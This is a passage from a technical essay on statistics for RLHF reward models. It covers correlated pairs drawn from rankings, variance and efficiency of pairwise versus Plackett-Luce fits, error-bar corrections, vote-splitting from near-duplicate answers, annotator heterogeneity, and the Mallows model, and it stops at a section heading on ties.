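When an annotator ranks answers A, B and C, A's comparisons with B and with C are not independent. If all orders are equally likely, A wins both comparisons one time in three, because it is the best of the three that often. If the comparisons were independent, A would win both one time in four. Two comparisons that share an answer therefore have a correlation of 1/3. Comparisons with no answer in common, such as A against B and C against D, are uncorrelated.

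Now count A's wins in one ranking. A takes part in K−1 comparisons, each with a variance of 1/4. The correlation adds 1/12 for each of the (K−1)(K−2) ways to pick one comparison and then another, so the variance of A's win count is

(K−1)/4 + (K−1)(K−2)/12 = (K−1)/4 × (K+1)/3.

Independent comparisons would give only (K−1)/4. The win count thus varies more than independence implies, by a factor of (K+1)/3.

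The same factor carries over to the rewards, because the pairwise fit computes them from the win counts. When the answers are nearly equal, it multiplies each answer's surplus of wins by 4/K. The formulas are simplest for a reward gap divided by √2, which statisticians call a contrast of unit length. If the pairs were independent, the matching difference in win counts would have a variance of K/4, and the contrast a variance of (4/K)² × K/4 = 4/K. For one ranking, this gives

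- claimed variance, treating pairs as independent: 4/K
- true variance of the pairwise estimate: 4(K+1)/(3K)
- variance of the Plackett-Luce estimate: (K−1)/(K−H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K.

The last formula comes from adding up the information in the annotator's successive choices. A choice among m equally good answers contributes 1 − 1/m, so a full ranking contributes K − H in total, spread evenly over K − 1 independent contrasts. With n rankings, all three variances are divided by n. The variance of the reward gap is twice that of the contrast.

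| | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one ranking | 6 | 36 |
| Claimed variance | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| True variance, pairwise estimate | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Variance, Plackett-Luce estimate | 1.57 | 1.30 |
| True variance ÷ claimed variance | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Efficiency of the pairwise estimate | 94% | 87.5% |
| Independent pairs with the same precision | 3.6 | 10.8 |

Efficiency is the Plackett-Luce variance divided by the pairwise variance. It is 87.5% for rankings of nine answers, so a developer who splits them into pairs needs about 14% more rankings to match the precision of the listwise fit. For rankings of four, the developer needs about 6% more. Splitting therefore loses little of the information in a ranking, but treating the pairs as independent greatly overstates how much information the ranking contains. A reported 95% interval would then contain the true gap only 87% of the time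 with four answers and 72% with nine.

The claimed variance falls by more than half when the list grows from four answers to nine, but the true variance falls by only 11%. A longer list adds little information about the gap between two given answers. Its main benefit is information about the gaps to the added answers.

This weakens the case for collecting rankings. Ranking nine answers reduces reading by a factor of 2.4, rather than the factor of 8 obtained by counting every pair, because the ranking is equivalent to only 10.8 independent comparisons. Those would require reading about 22 answers instead of nine. By the same calculation, the maximum of 1.2 million pairs in InstructGPT's training set is equivalent to at most about 359,000 independent ones, ignoring ties.

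These figures are calculated for a fixed set of equally good answers. When the answers are not equally good, the factor varies from gap to gap. For the three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the same method gives 1.19 for the gap between A and B, 1.30 for A and C, and 1.39 for B and C. With three equally good answers, the factor would be 1.33 for every gap.

Simulations by Han and Xu with unequal rewards also nearly match the formula. When 1,000 items appeared in lists of five, the standard deviation was 0.130 for the pairwise estimate and 0.124 for the full-likelihood estimate. The pairwise estimate's efficiency was therefore 91%, compared with 92% from the formula for K = 5.

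The figures apply only roughly to a neural network, because its training data usually contain one ranking of each list and the scores of all answers depend on the same weights. Annotators may also make errors that the Plackett-Luce model does not include. If an annotator misreads the prompt, the whole ranking can be wrong, and its pairs are then even less independent than the formula assumes.

### Two estimators in a model of InstructGPT's method

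Zhu and colleagues compared the same two estimators in their simplified reward model, where each prompt has its own answers. They proved an upper bound on the error of each estimator. Both bounds have the form

error ≤ constant × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)]

where d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and γ becomes smaller as the model allows more extreme rewards. The n in both bounds is the number of rankings, so neither treats the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 observations.

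The bound for the listwise estimate has an additional factor of K⁴ inside the square root, which multiplies the whole bound by 16 for four answers and by 81 for nine. This larger bound does not show that splitting is more accurate, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be. Zhu and colleagues think the additional factor probably comes from a loose proof.

In their other comparison, both estimates approach the true parameters as the number of rankings grows, but the listwise estimate has the smaller variance. This follows from a general theorem that, in large samples, no estimator of the pairwise kind can be more precise than maximum likelihood with a correct model. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings and three features, the listwise estimate also had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine answers than with four. The calculation above shows the same pattern.

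The result assumes a linear reward with fixed features and annotators who follow Plackett-Luce exactly. Under those assumptions the listwise loss is the better choice, but the efficiencies of 94% and 87.5% suggest that the gain is modest for lists as short as InstructGPT's. The gain could disappear if annotators depart from Plackett-Luce, because maximum likelihood is only guaranteed to be the most precise method when the assumed model is correct.

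Accurate error bars matter more in another part of the paper, where Zhu and colleagues use them to choose answers. Their example has four possible answers. Picking the one with the highest learned reward earns at least 0.1 less than the best possible reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. A pessimistic method, which judges answers by the low end of a confidence range, approaches the best possible reward as the data grow because it marks down answers that the data cover poorly. A developer who computed the range as if all pairs were independent would mark those answers down too little. In the equal-answers case, the range would be too narrow by a factor of 1.3 for rankings of four and 1.8 for rankings of nine.

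### Overfitting in a single pass

Training a neural network on dependent pairs can also harm the rewards it learns. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled InstructGPT's pairs, after a single pass the reward model fitted the training pairs well but new pairs badly.

They attribute the overfitting to repetition. Each gradient update adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of data. Shuffling scatters an answer's pairs across the training run, so each answer can appear in K−1 separate updates. With nine answers, the network processes the same text up to eight times in a single pass through the data. Reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for one pass only, but this precaution does not prevent repetition when the pairs are shuffled.

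The logical links between pairs probably make overfitting worse. Once the network has fitted the pairs in which A beats other answers and those answers beat C, it can predict that A beats C by recognising the two texts. The loss on that pair is then low even if the network has learned nothing about what makes an answer good.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed the problem by putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same update, so the weights change once per ranking. The update pushes each answer's score in proportion to its actual wins minus its predicted wins. If a ranking has nine answers and all their scores start at 0, each answer has four predicted wins out of eight comparisons. The top answer wins all eight, four more than predicted, so its score goes up. The fifth wins four, so its score gets no push. The last wins none, four fewer than predicted, so its score goes down. The update thus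 treats the ranking as one observation of where each answer finished.

According to the paper, this change greatly improved both accuracy and log loss (the average pairwise loss) on validation data. Accuracy depends on which of two answers gets the higher reward, while log loss also penalises reward gaps that are too large for the evidence, so shuffling had probably damaged both the order and the scale of the rewards. Repetition may not have been the only cause, because the new loss also changed how much each prompt counted. It averaged over each prompt's pairs, whereas a shuffled dataset counts every pair equally.

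The same risk exists wherever one answer appears in several pairs. For example, if a training program shuffled the pairs in the expert dataset that pairs one accepted answer with several rejected ones, it would process the typical accepted answer about 2.4 times per pass through the data.

Even when the pairs are grouped, the loss still multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent, so error bars computed from it would still be too narrow.

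### How much a long ranking should count

A ranking of nine contains more evidence than a ranking of four, but less than its number of pairs suggests, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give each ranking.

The variance calculation suggests a compromise between weighting every pair equally and giving every prompt the same total weight, as InstructGPT does. Weighting each pair by 3/(K+1) cancels the overstatement factor, so a ranking's total weight equals the number of independent pairs it is equivalent to. Rankings of 4 and 9 responses then have total weights of 3.6 and 10.8, a ratio of 1 to 3, which is close to the 3 to 8 ratio from Khetan and Oh's weights.

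The table compares the three weightings for a dataset in which half the rankings have four answers and half have nine. It assumes equally good answers and a linear reward whose features vary equally in both groups. The last column shows how much larger each weighting's variance is than the lowest of the three.

| Weight of each pair | Total, K = 4 | Total, K = 9 | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|---|
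| 1 | 6 | 36 | 6% |
| 2/(K(K−1)), as in InstructGPT | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 3/(K+1) | 3.6 | 10.8 | 0% |

Counting every pair equally loses little precision, even though it gives long rankings too much influence. InstructGPT's average loses as much precision as throwing away a quarter of the data, so it is hard to justify by precision alone. The overfitting result doesn't require the average either, since a developer could put a prompt's pairs into one update and still weight them by 3/(K+1).

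A developer may also choose equal totals so that all prompts matter equally when the network can't fit them all. Another reason is that annotators may take less care over each answer when ranking nine than when ranking four, while the weight of 3/(K+1) assumes they take the same care however long the list is.

Weighting matters less when list lengths are similar. Han and Xu also simulated lists of three to six items with equally weighted pairs, and the pairwise estimate was about 89% efficient. For that mixture, the same calculation predicts 90% with equal weights and 92% if each pair is weighted by 3/(K+1).

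### Correcting the error bars

A developer who keeps the pairwise loss can still get honest error bars. Statisticians call a loss of this kind a *composite likelihood*, meaning a product of the probabilities of small parts of the data that ignores how the parts depend on one another. Cattelan describes the standard correction for paired comparisons. For a single contrast it is

variance = G / S²

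where S is the curvature of the loss at its minimum and G is the variance of the gradient, the slope that drives training. If all pairs were independent, G would equal S, and the formula would reduce to the usual 1/S.

To estimate G, a program sums the gradient over each judge's pairs and measures how much these sums vary between judges. For rankings, it sums over the pairs from each ranking. For K equally good answers, S is K/4 and G is K(K+1)/12, which gives the true variance in the table, 4(K+1)/(3K). Cattelan applies the formula to a more complex composite likelihood, built from the joint probabilities of two comparisons at a time, but the formula works the same way for the pairwise loss.

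With this variance correction, nominal 95% intervals in Han and Xu's main simulations contained the true value 94.6% to 95.0% of the time. The correction was less reliable when some items were compared much more often than others. After the researchers added many extra comparisons among 30 of 300 items, coverage for those 30 fell well below 95%.

Significance tests need correcting too. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much the fit worsens when two answers are constrained to have the same reward. Cattelan warns that the usual threshold for this test is wrong for a composite likelihood. In the equal-answers case with K = 9, the test statistic is 3.33 times too large on average. Weighting each pair by 3/(K+1) fixes this as well, because it makes G equal to S, though only approximately when the answers are unequal.

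Building the loss from larger pieces, such as triples instead of pairs, does not reliably fix the problem. According to *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (2016), larger pieces can give less precise estimates when the data are strongly dependent, although intuition suggests the opposite. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood avoids this problem when the model is right, because it is not a composite likelihood.

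Tests that compare two groups of people can go wrong in the same way. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether two groups have the same preferences. The version for paired comparisons makes almost no assumptions about the win probabilities, but it assumes that the outcomes are independent. The paper provides separate tests for rankings. A developer who split rankings into pairs and used the paired-comparison test would probably find differences between annotator groups too often.

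A simpler approach is to resample whole prompts. A program draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each drawn prompt, and recomputes the result. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the error bar. The method does not require knowing how the pairs within a prompt are related. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models, computes its 95% intervals this way.

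Resampling prompts does not capture dependence between prompts, such as when the same annotator ranks many of them. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts, or about 830 each. If one of them liked long answers, that preference would have affected hundreds of rankings. Ouyang and colleagues measured this kind of dependence by dividing the contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the held-out group. Error bars that cover new annotators have to be calculated by resampling annotators as well as prompts, and 40 annotators are a small sample however many pairs they produce.

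### Splitting and counting test data

Dependence can also make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose a developer shuffles all the pairs and sets aside a random 10% for testing. If the training set contains A over B and B over C, testing on A and C isn't a fair test, because the training pairs already imply the result. With rankings of four answers, the training pairs imply about 43% of the test pairs. With rankings of nine, they imply nearly three quarters. Even when the training pairs don't imply the result, the reward model has usually trained on both answers in other pairs.

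The remedy is to put all pairs from a prompt in either the training set or the test set. OpenAI went further and kept all of a customer's prompts in the same set, which also prevents similar prompts from one customer from appearing in both.

Even with a clean split, test pairs measure accuracy less precisely than the same number of independent pairs would. If all K answers are equally good, the variance of the measured accuracy is (2K+5)/9 times as large, or 1.44 times for four answers and 2.56 times for nine. A test set of 1,000 rankings of nine answers contains 36,000 pairs but measures accuracy only about as precisely as 14,000 independent ones.

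More answers per prompt can still improve a test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that measures of a reward model's error predicted regret better when the test set had five answers per prompt instead of two. Regret is the shortfall in quality of a language model trained on that reward model. But five answers per prompt also means more answers in total, and according to the paper, the comparison can be unfair unless that total stays fixed. With 1,000 answers, a developer could test 500 prompts with one pair each or 200 prompts with ten pairs each. The second test set has four times as many pairs but covers fewer than half as many prompts.

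## When annotators do not choose as the ranking model assumes

So far the listwise loss has had a small advantage. Splitting rankings of four to nine answers into all their pairs requires 6% to 14% more rankings for the same precision, and both methods converge to the true rewards. But that comparison assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model. When they don't, the two losses can converge to different rewards no matter how much data the developer collects, and the rewards from the listwise loss are often further from the true ones.

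### Similar answers split the vote

The Plackett-Luce model assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means the odds of choosing one answer over another do not depend on which other answers the annotator sees. Under the model, if annotators pick A twice as often as B from a list of three, they also do so from a list of nine.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this fails. A chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and half of them prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. When "feline" is added as a third option, dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline" because the two words mean the same animal. "Dog" then gets half the choices and the other two get a quarter each, so the odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from 1:1 to 2:1 although nobody's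 preferences have changed. A Plackett-Luce model that gives all three options equal rewards predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time.

The failure occurs only when some answers are near-duplicates and people have lasting differences in taste. The noise in a random utility model is then no longer independent, because anyone who likes "cat" more than average also likes "feline" more than average. Near-duplicates are common in preference data because one language model often writes several of the answers to a prompt.

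IIA is stronger than the property that made all-pairs breaking work. Half of the people rank "dog" above "cat" whether or not "feline" is on the list. But adding "feline" lowers how often "cat" comes first, from half the time to a quarter.

### A reward model that learned the minority's taste

Xu and colleagues showed the effect in reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model. They sampled answers to a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 answers tended to be short, and the GPT-4 answers more informative. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators. The researchers told it to look for an informative answer in 70% of the choices and a concise one in the other 30%.

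They built two training sets of 800 queries, one with a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer for each query, and the other with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After training on lists of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

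The annotators in this experiment only chose a favourite answer and didn't rank the rest. The loss was a softmax over the list, which is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. The result is therefore evidence against fitting best-of-K choices this way, but the experiment didn't test losses that use full rankings.

The reversal follows from vote-splitting. Three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Under the softmax loss, this implies odds of 1.29 to 1 in favour of GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues prove a general version for two kinds of answers. With enough data, the loss favours the worse kind if the share of people who prefer the better kind is smaller than the better kind's average share of the answers in mixed lists. The error is therefore more likely when the language model already writes mostly good answers. In their simulation,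 60% of people preferred the kind that the starting model produced 80% of the time. Training on pairs reinforced that kind, but training on larger sets led the model to produce the other kind almost exclusively.

The paper's explanation of the experiment contains a slip. In its example, an annotator picks the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5. The paper says that under IIA, adding two more informative answers would raise this probability to 2/3, but it would actually fall to 2/11. A softmax model would predict 2/3 for a pair after training on lists of four answers in which the concise answer still got 2/5 of the choices.

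### Five treatments of the same preferences

The paper also works through a smaller case. Answers y1 and y2 are of one kind, which 60% of people prefer, and y3 is of another, which 40% prefer. Everyone is indifferent between y1 and y2. In a direct comparison, y3 beats y1 40% of the time, so the true odds of y3 over y1 are 40/60, or 2/3.

If annotators choose the best of the three, they pick y1 and y2 30% of the time each and y3 40% of the time. The softmax fit puts the odds of y3 over y1 at 0.4/0.3 = 4/3, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

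Breaking each choice into pairs of the winner against the rest gives the same result. Between y3 and y1, y3 wins in the 40% of cases where it is chosen and y1 wins in the 30% where it is chosen, a ratio of 4/3. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from longer lists into pairs might be more robust, but this conversion doesn't help here, although it is harmless under Plackett-Luce. Pairing the winner with one randomly chosen loser doesn't help either, because it halves the frequency of each pair and leaves the ratio at 4/3.

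Now let the annotators rank all three answers, breaking ties between y1 and y2 by a coin toss. In 60% of rankings y3 comes last, and in 40% it comes first. For the Plackett-Luce fit, give y1 and y2 a weight of 1 and y3 a weight of w. The average log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

0.4 ln w − ln(2 + w) − 0.6 ln(1 + w).

The Plackett-Luce likelihood is highest where 0.4/w = 1/(2 + w) + 0.6/(1 + w), which gives w = 1/2. The fit correctly scores y3 below y1, but the reward gap is 0.69 instead of 0.41. The fitted odds are a compromise between first and second choices. First choices alone would give y3 odds of 4/3 against y1, while second choices alone would give odds of zero, because y3 is never picked second. The compromise can also reverse a close majority. If 53% of people preferred y3 to y1, the fit would still score y3 lower.

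Breaking the full rankings into all pairs gives the true odds. Of every 100 rankings, y3 is above y1 in 40 and below it in 60. The counts are the same for y3 and y2, while y1 and y2 each rank above the other in 50. Weights of 1, 1 and 2/3 for y1, y2 and y3 match all three counts.

Pairing only the best answer with the worst also gives 2/3 here, because y3 is always at one end of the ranking. The same selection doubles the gap between some answers under Plackett-Luce, so this success depends entirely on the example.

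More near-duplicates make the errors worse. The table gives the learned odds of the minority's answer over any one of the majority's answers, with the population still split 60 to 40.

| Copies of the majority's answer | All pairs | Best-of-K softmax, or winner against the rest | Plackett-Luce on full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
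| 8 | 0.67 | 5.33 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the list has nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked, and the Plackett-Luce gap is more than three times the true gap. These values are extreme because real answers are rarely such perfect copies, and people seldom divide into two camps with no noise.

### Why all pairs keep the right frequencies

All-pairs breaking succeeds here because it counts how often annotators rank one answer above another, for every pair of answers. In a random utility model, whether an annotator ranks y3 above y1 depends only on their impressions of those two answers, so the share of rankings with y3 above y1 equals the share of people who would prefer y3 if they saw only those two. This holds for noise of any shape, for noise correlated between answers, and for any mixture of people with different tastes.

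Other methods need more than that. Winner-against-the-rest records a pair only when one of its members beats the whole list, so its counts depend on the other answers, and this dependence cancels only under IIA. The Plackett-Luce likelihood uses the probability of each choice from each remaining list and must fit them all with one set of scores. Azari Soufiani and colleagues accordingly give a general condition on the noise under which all-pairs breaking is the only consistent breaking.

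Comparisons pooled across annotators show how often the population prefers one answer to another, which is not the same as its average reward. Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time. Everyone might choose A with probability 0.6, which makes the average reward gap 0.41, or half might choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, which makes the average gap 0.67. The comparisons look identical in both cases. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with only two kinds of annotators and unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward from such data.

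Anonymous pairwise data also do not show how widely annotators' preferences vary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator that minimizes an average loss, as the usual ones do, can consistently estimate how much a reward gap varies between users unless the data identify the annotators. It also constructs a population with strong but opposed preferences that produces the same pairwise data as an indifferent one. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a near-even split in anonymous win-or-loss labels can come from stable differences between people or from annotators who had no preference but were made to choose, and a better estimator cannot tell the two apart.

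Rankings contain some of the missing information, but splitting them into pairs discards it. In the 60/40 population, y3 never finishes second. If annotators instead shared the same rewards, with weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, and followed Plackett-Luce, y3 would finish second 30% of the time, yet the pair counts would be the same. A developer who wants to know whether annotators fall into camps should therefore keep the original rankings, even if the reward model trains on pairs.

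### Pair frequencies that no single score can fit

Correct pair frequencies lead to correct rewards only if some set of scores reproduces them, and there may be no such set when annotators belong to groups with different preferences. Suppose 65% of annotators rank three answers C, A, B and the other 35% rank them A, B, C. Then C beats each of the other answers 65% of the time, and A always beats B. Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce these figures, because any finite gap between the scores of A and B gives B some chance of winning.

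The pairwise fit still matches each answer's average rank and therefore its average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordering answers by average win rate resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Here A wins 67.5% of its comparisons and C wins 65%. The fit therefore scores A slightly above C and predicts that A beats C 52% of the time, when the actual rate is 35%. Plackett-Luce also wrongly favors A, predicting 56%. The best-of-three softmax, which failed on the earlier example, puts C first.

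In such cases, the choice of answers on the list affects the ranking even with the pairwise loss. Adding a near-duplicate of A that annotators prefer to A half the time lowers A's win rate to 61.7%, because A wins only half of its comparisons with the duplicate. C's win rate stays at 65%, so C moves to the top even though annotators' preferences between A and C haven't changed.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard pairwise fit is not robust to near-duplicates in this sense. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each pair then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the answer it copies, so adding one hardly changes the learned rewards. But the method guarantees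 only this stability. In the example above, it would restore A to the top, against the wishes of 65% of annotators.

The paper tests the idea on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average reward. When the researchers added near-duplicates, art had the highest average. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

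Pairwise data give even less protection when a method treats an answer's probability as its reward. Xu and colleagues analyse one such method, inclusive learning, which is meant to make a language model's outputs reflect the variety of people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another. If each idea can be expressed in ten ways, the method produces the first 60% of the time, as intended. If the second can instead be expressed in a hundred ways, the first appears only 13% of the time. Longer messages can be reworded in more ways, so the researchers expect a bias towards long answers.

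### Judgments that depend on the rest of the list

Breaking a ranking into all its pairs no longer generally protects against distortion when the other answers change how an annotator sees a given one. A thorough answer may look better next to a careless one, or an annotator may notice that an answer omits something only after seeing another that includes it.

*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) describes a model that allows this. As in Plackett-Luce, the annotator repeatedly chooses the best remaining item. But each item's score is a sum of terms, one for each other item still on the list, rather than a fixed reward, so any item can raise or lower the appeal of any other.

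Suppose answers A and B are evenly matched when only those two are shown, but adding C makes A three times as attractive. With all three shown, A has a weight of 3 and B and C each have a weight of 1, so A comes first 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. When C comes first, the annotator is equally likely to put A or B second. A therefore ranks above B in 70% of rankings, although it would win only 50% of direct comparisons. All-pairs breaking preserves the 70%, so the reward model learns a gap of about 0.8 between A and B, whereas two-answer comparisons would give no gap. It's not obvious which figure is right, since users of a chatbot usually see a single answer. But a developer who mixes rankings with two-answer comparisons would be combining measurements of different things.

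*Learning Rich Rankings* shows that real rankings depart from Plackett-Luce. On 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data was 14.24 under Plackett-Luce and 13.47 under a more flexible model, which gave a typical ranking about twice the probability. If every order were equally likely, the figure would be 15.10. The flexible model also did better on Irish election ballots, NASCAR races and search results, but not on one collection of smaller datasets.

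On the ballots, the gain came just below first place. The researchers suggest that many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop, so a voter's first choice strongly predicts the second. Candidates of one party resemble the near-duplicate answers above, and a mixture of party supporters would produce the same pattern without anyone's judgment depending on the list. A developer therefore can't tell from a better fit to the data whether all-pairs breaking is safe.

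A more direct test is to show similar annotators some pairs from the rankings as separate comparisons. Any random utility model implies that A beats B equally often in both formats, so a clear difference in the win rates would mean that judgments depend on the task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends similar checks, such as presenting equivalent items with different wording, because annotators sometimes construct a preference on the spot or have none to report.

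### Less care further down the list

Under Plackett-Luce, annotators distinguish between two answers just as reliably when ranking them eighth and ninth as when ranking them first and second. Economists and marketing researchers have doubted this since the 1980s. They call the model the rank-ordered or exploded logit, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes, and they fit it to surveys in which people rank products or policies.

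*The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) reviews a pattern in these surveys. When researchers fit the model to first choices only, then add second choices, then third, the estimated effects often shrink at each step. If the model were correct, they would stay the same apart from sampling error. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to rank many options and become less certain about the ones they like less.

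Suppose that an annotator picks the best of the three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1 exactly as Plackett-Luce predicts, then orders the other two by a coin toss. The fits give these reward gaps:

| Fit | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Winner against the rest | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All pairs | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plackett-Luce on full rankings | 0.59 | 0.20 |

All three methods keep the order, but the two that use the lower places compress the rewards, especially the gap between the weaker answers. A reward model trained with either would be poor at telling bad answers from mediocre ones. All-pairs breaking does not protect against this in general because the noise depends on an answer's place in the ranking, which no random utility model allows.

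The best way to use a ranking depends on how annotators depart from the model. If they are careless about the lower places, the developer should use only the top choices. If they differ in taste and the answers include near-duplicates, using only the top choices can reverse the learned order, and it is much safer to break the ranking into all its pairs.

Annotators also differ in how far down a list they can rank reliably. Using complete rankings can cause substantial bias if some respondents cannot rank all the options, according to *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (2012). The paper's model estimates people's ranking abilities along with their preferences, so it can use the lower ranks from those who rank them well.

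### Shrinking gaps without careless annotators

Yan and Yoo show that the same shrinkage can appear when everyone ranks with equal care. Their example has three options with evenly spaced true utilities and uniform noise in place of Gumbel noise. The model estimates an upper gap of 0.94 and a lower gap of 1.27 when fitted to first choices, and gaps of 0.96 and 0.88 when fitted to full rankings. The estimated distance from the best to the worst option shrinks by 17%, although the simulated people are no less certain about their lower choices.

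All-pairs breaking, calculated from their table of ranking probabilities, gives 0.96 for both gaps, and its predicted win rates are within half a percentage point of the true ones. The Plackett-Luce fit is off by up to 1.2 points, and the fit to first choices by up to 6. Assuming the wrong noise distribution is therefore a minor problem for either method that uses the full ranking, but a more serious one for best-of-K choices.

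Estimates can shrink because annotators were careless or because the model assumes the wrong shape of noise, so shrinkage alone doesn't show carelessness. Repeating some of the lower-placed comparisons as separate pairs would also help tell these causes apart. If annotators were careless, preferences should be clearer in the separate pairs than in the rankings, whereas if only the shape of the noise is wrong, the win rates should agree.

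A developer could also avoid assuming a noise distribution by using the estimator that Yan and Yoo (2019) developed in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*. With full rankings, it also allows tastes to vary between people and noise to be correlated between options. But the basic estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of people instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

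It can also matter whether annotators rank from the top down or the bottom up. Seshadri and colleagues point out that repeatedly eliminating the worst item generally leads to a different family of models from repeatedly choosing the best. If an annotator ranks the same three answers by repeatedly removing the worst one left, with probability proportional to e^(−r), a Plackett-Luce fit to the rankings gives gaps of 0.69 and 0.61. All-pairs breaking gives the correct 0.69 for both, because every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

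### The Mallows model

Some models of rankings have no rewards at all. The best known is the *Mallows model*, which starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In the form that Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, give,

P(ranking) = φ^d / (sum of φ^d over all rankings)

where d is the distance from the central ranking and φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the annotators vary. The usual distance is the number of pairs in the opposite order. Tang and Feng let both the central ranking and φ depend on the prompt, and use a variant with a different distance to train language models.

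Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C and φ is 1/2. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of 38.1%, and each reversed pair halves the probability. A beats B 66.7% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 76.2% of the time. Plackett-Luce with weights of 4, 2 and 1 gives the same probabilities for the first two pairs but 80% for the third.

Repeated choice can also generate Mallows rankings, but the choices violate IIA. While B is on the list, the annotator is four times as likely to choose A as C. Once B is gone, the annotator is twice as likely to choose A as C, because A is now only one place ahead of C.

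The conversion hardly matters in this example, since all-pairs breaking gives two gaps of 0.62 and the Plackett-Luce fit gives gaps of 0.61 and 0.60. Neither pair of gaps is true or false, because the model represents only each answer's place in the ranking, not how much better one answer is than another. Its main weakness as a description of answers to a prompt is that it cannot represent a case where A is far better than B while B and C are almost equally good.

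Seshadri and colleagues found that the Mallows model predicted held-out rankings far worse than Plackett-Luce. On the sushi data it scored 22.23, worse than a model that treats all orders as equally likely. The fitting method may partly explain this, because finding the best central ranking is computationally hard in general and the researchers used a fast approximation.

### Small changes with large effects

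A model can turn small errors in some preferences into large errors in others, even when it describes annotators well. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) study this effect for pairs that are not in the training data.

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B are the odds of A over C multiplied by the odds of C over B. Suppose that in the data A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, but A and B are never compared. An error of about one percentage point in the trained model's estimate for A over C can then greatly change its prediction for A over B. If the model estimates that A beats C 98.01% of the time, it predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. If it estimates 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper gives 96%).

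The researchers tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, the second animal's win rate over the third varied between datasets, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in that win rate could move the trained model's preference probabilities from near 0 to near 1. Some large shifts occurred where the theory did not predict them. The researchers tentatively attribute these to the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties.

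Splitting a full ranking into all possible pairs reduces this risk because no comparison is left out of the data. Methods that keep only the best and worst answers omit most pairs and select for the one-sided preferences that cause the risk.

Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the probability of a ranking of three or more items is less sensitive than the probability of a pairwise preference, and suggest that training on longer rankings could make models more robust. But their proof compares predictions of different outcomes. A Plackett-Luce model and a Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards give the same probability that A beats B, so an error in the rewards changes that probability equally in both.

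## How ties are dropped, split or modelled

Every pair in the pairwise loss needs a winner, but annotators don't always name one. An InstructGPT contractor who put two summaries of the parrot article in the same column preferred neither. A developer can drop such a pair, count it as half a win for each answer, pick a winner at random, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. These treatments can lead to different reward gaps, and which is harmless depends on why the annotator declared a tie.

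### What a tie may mean

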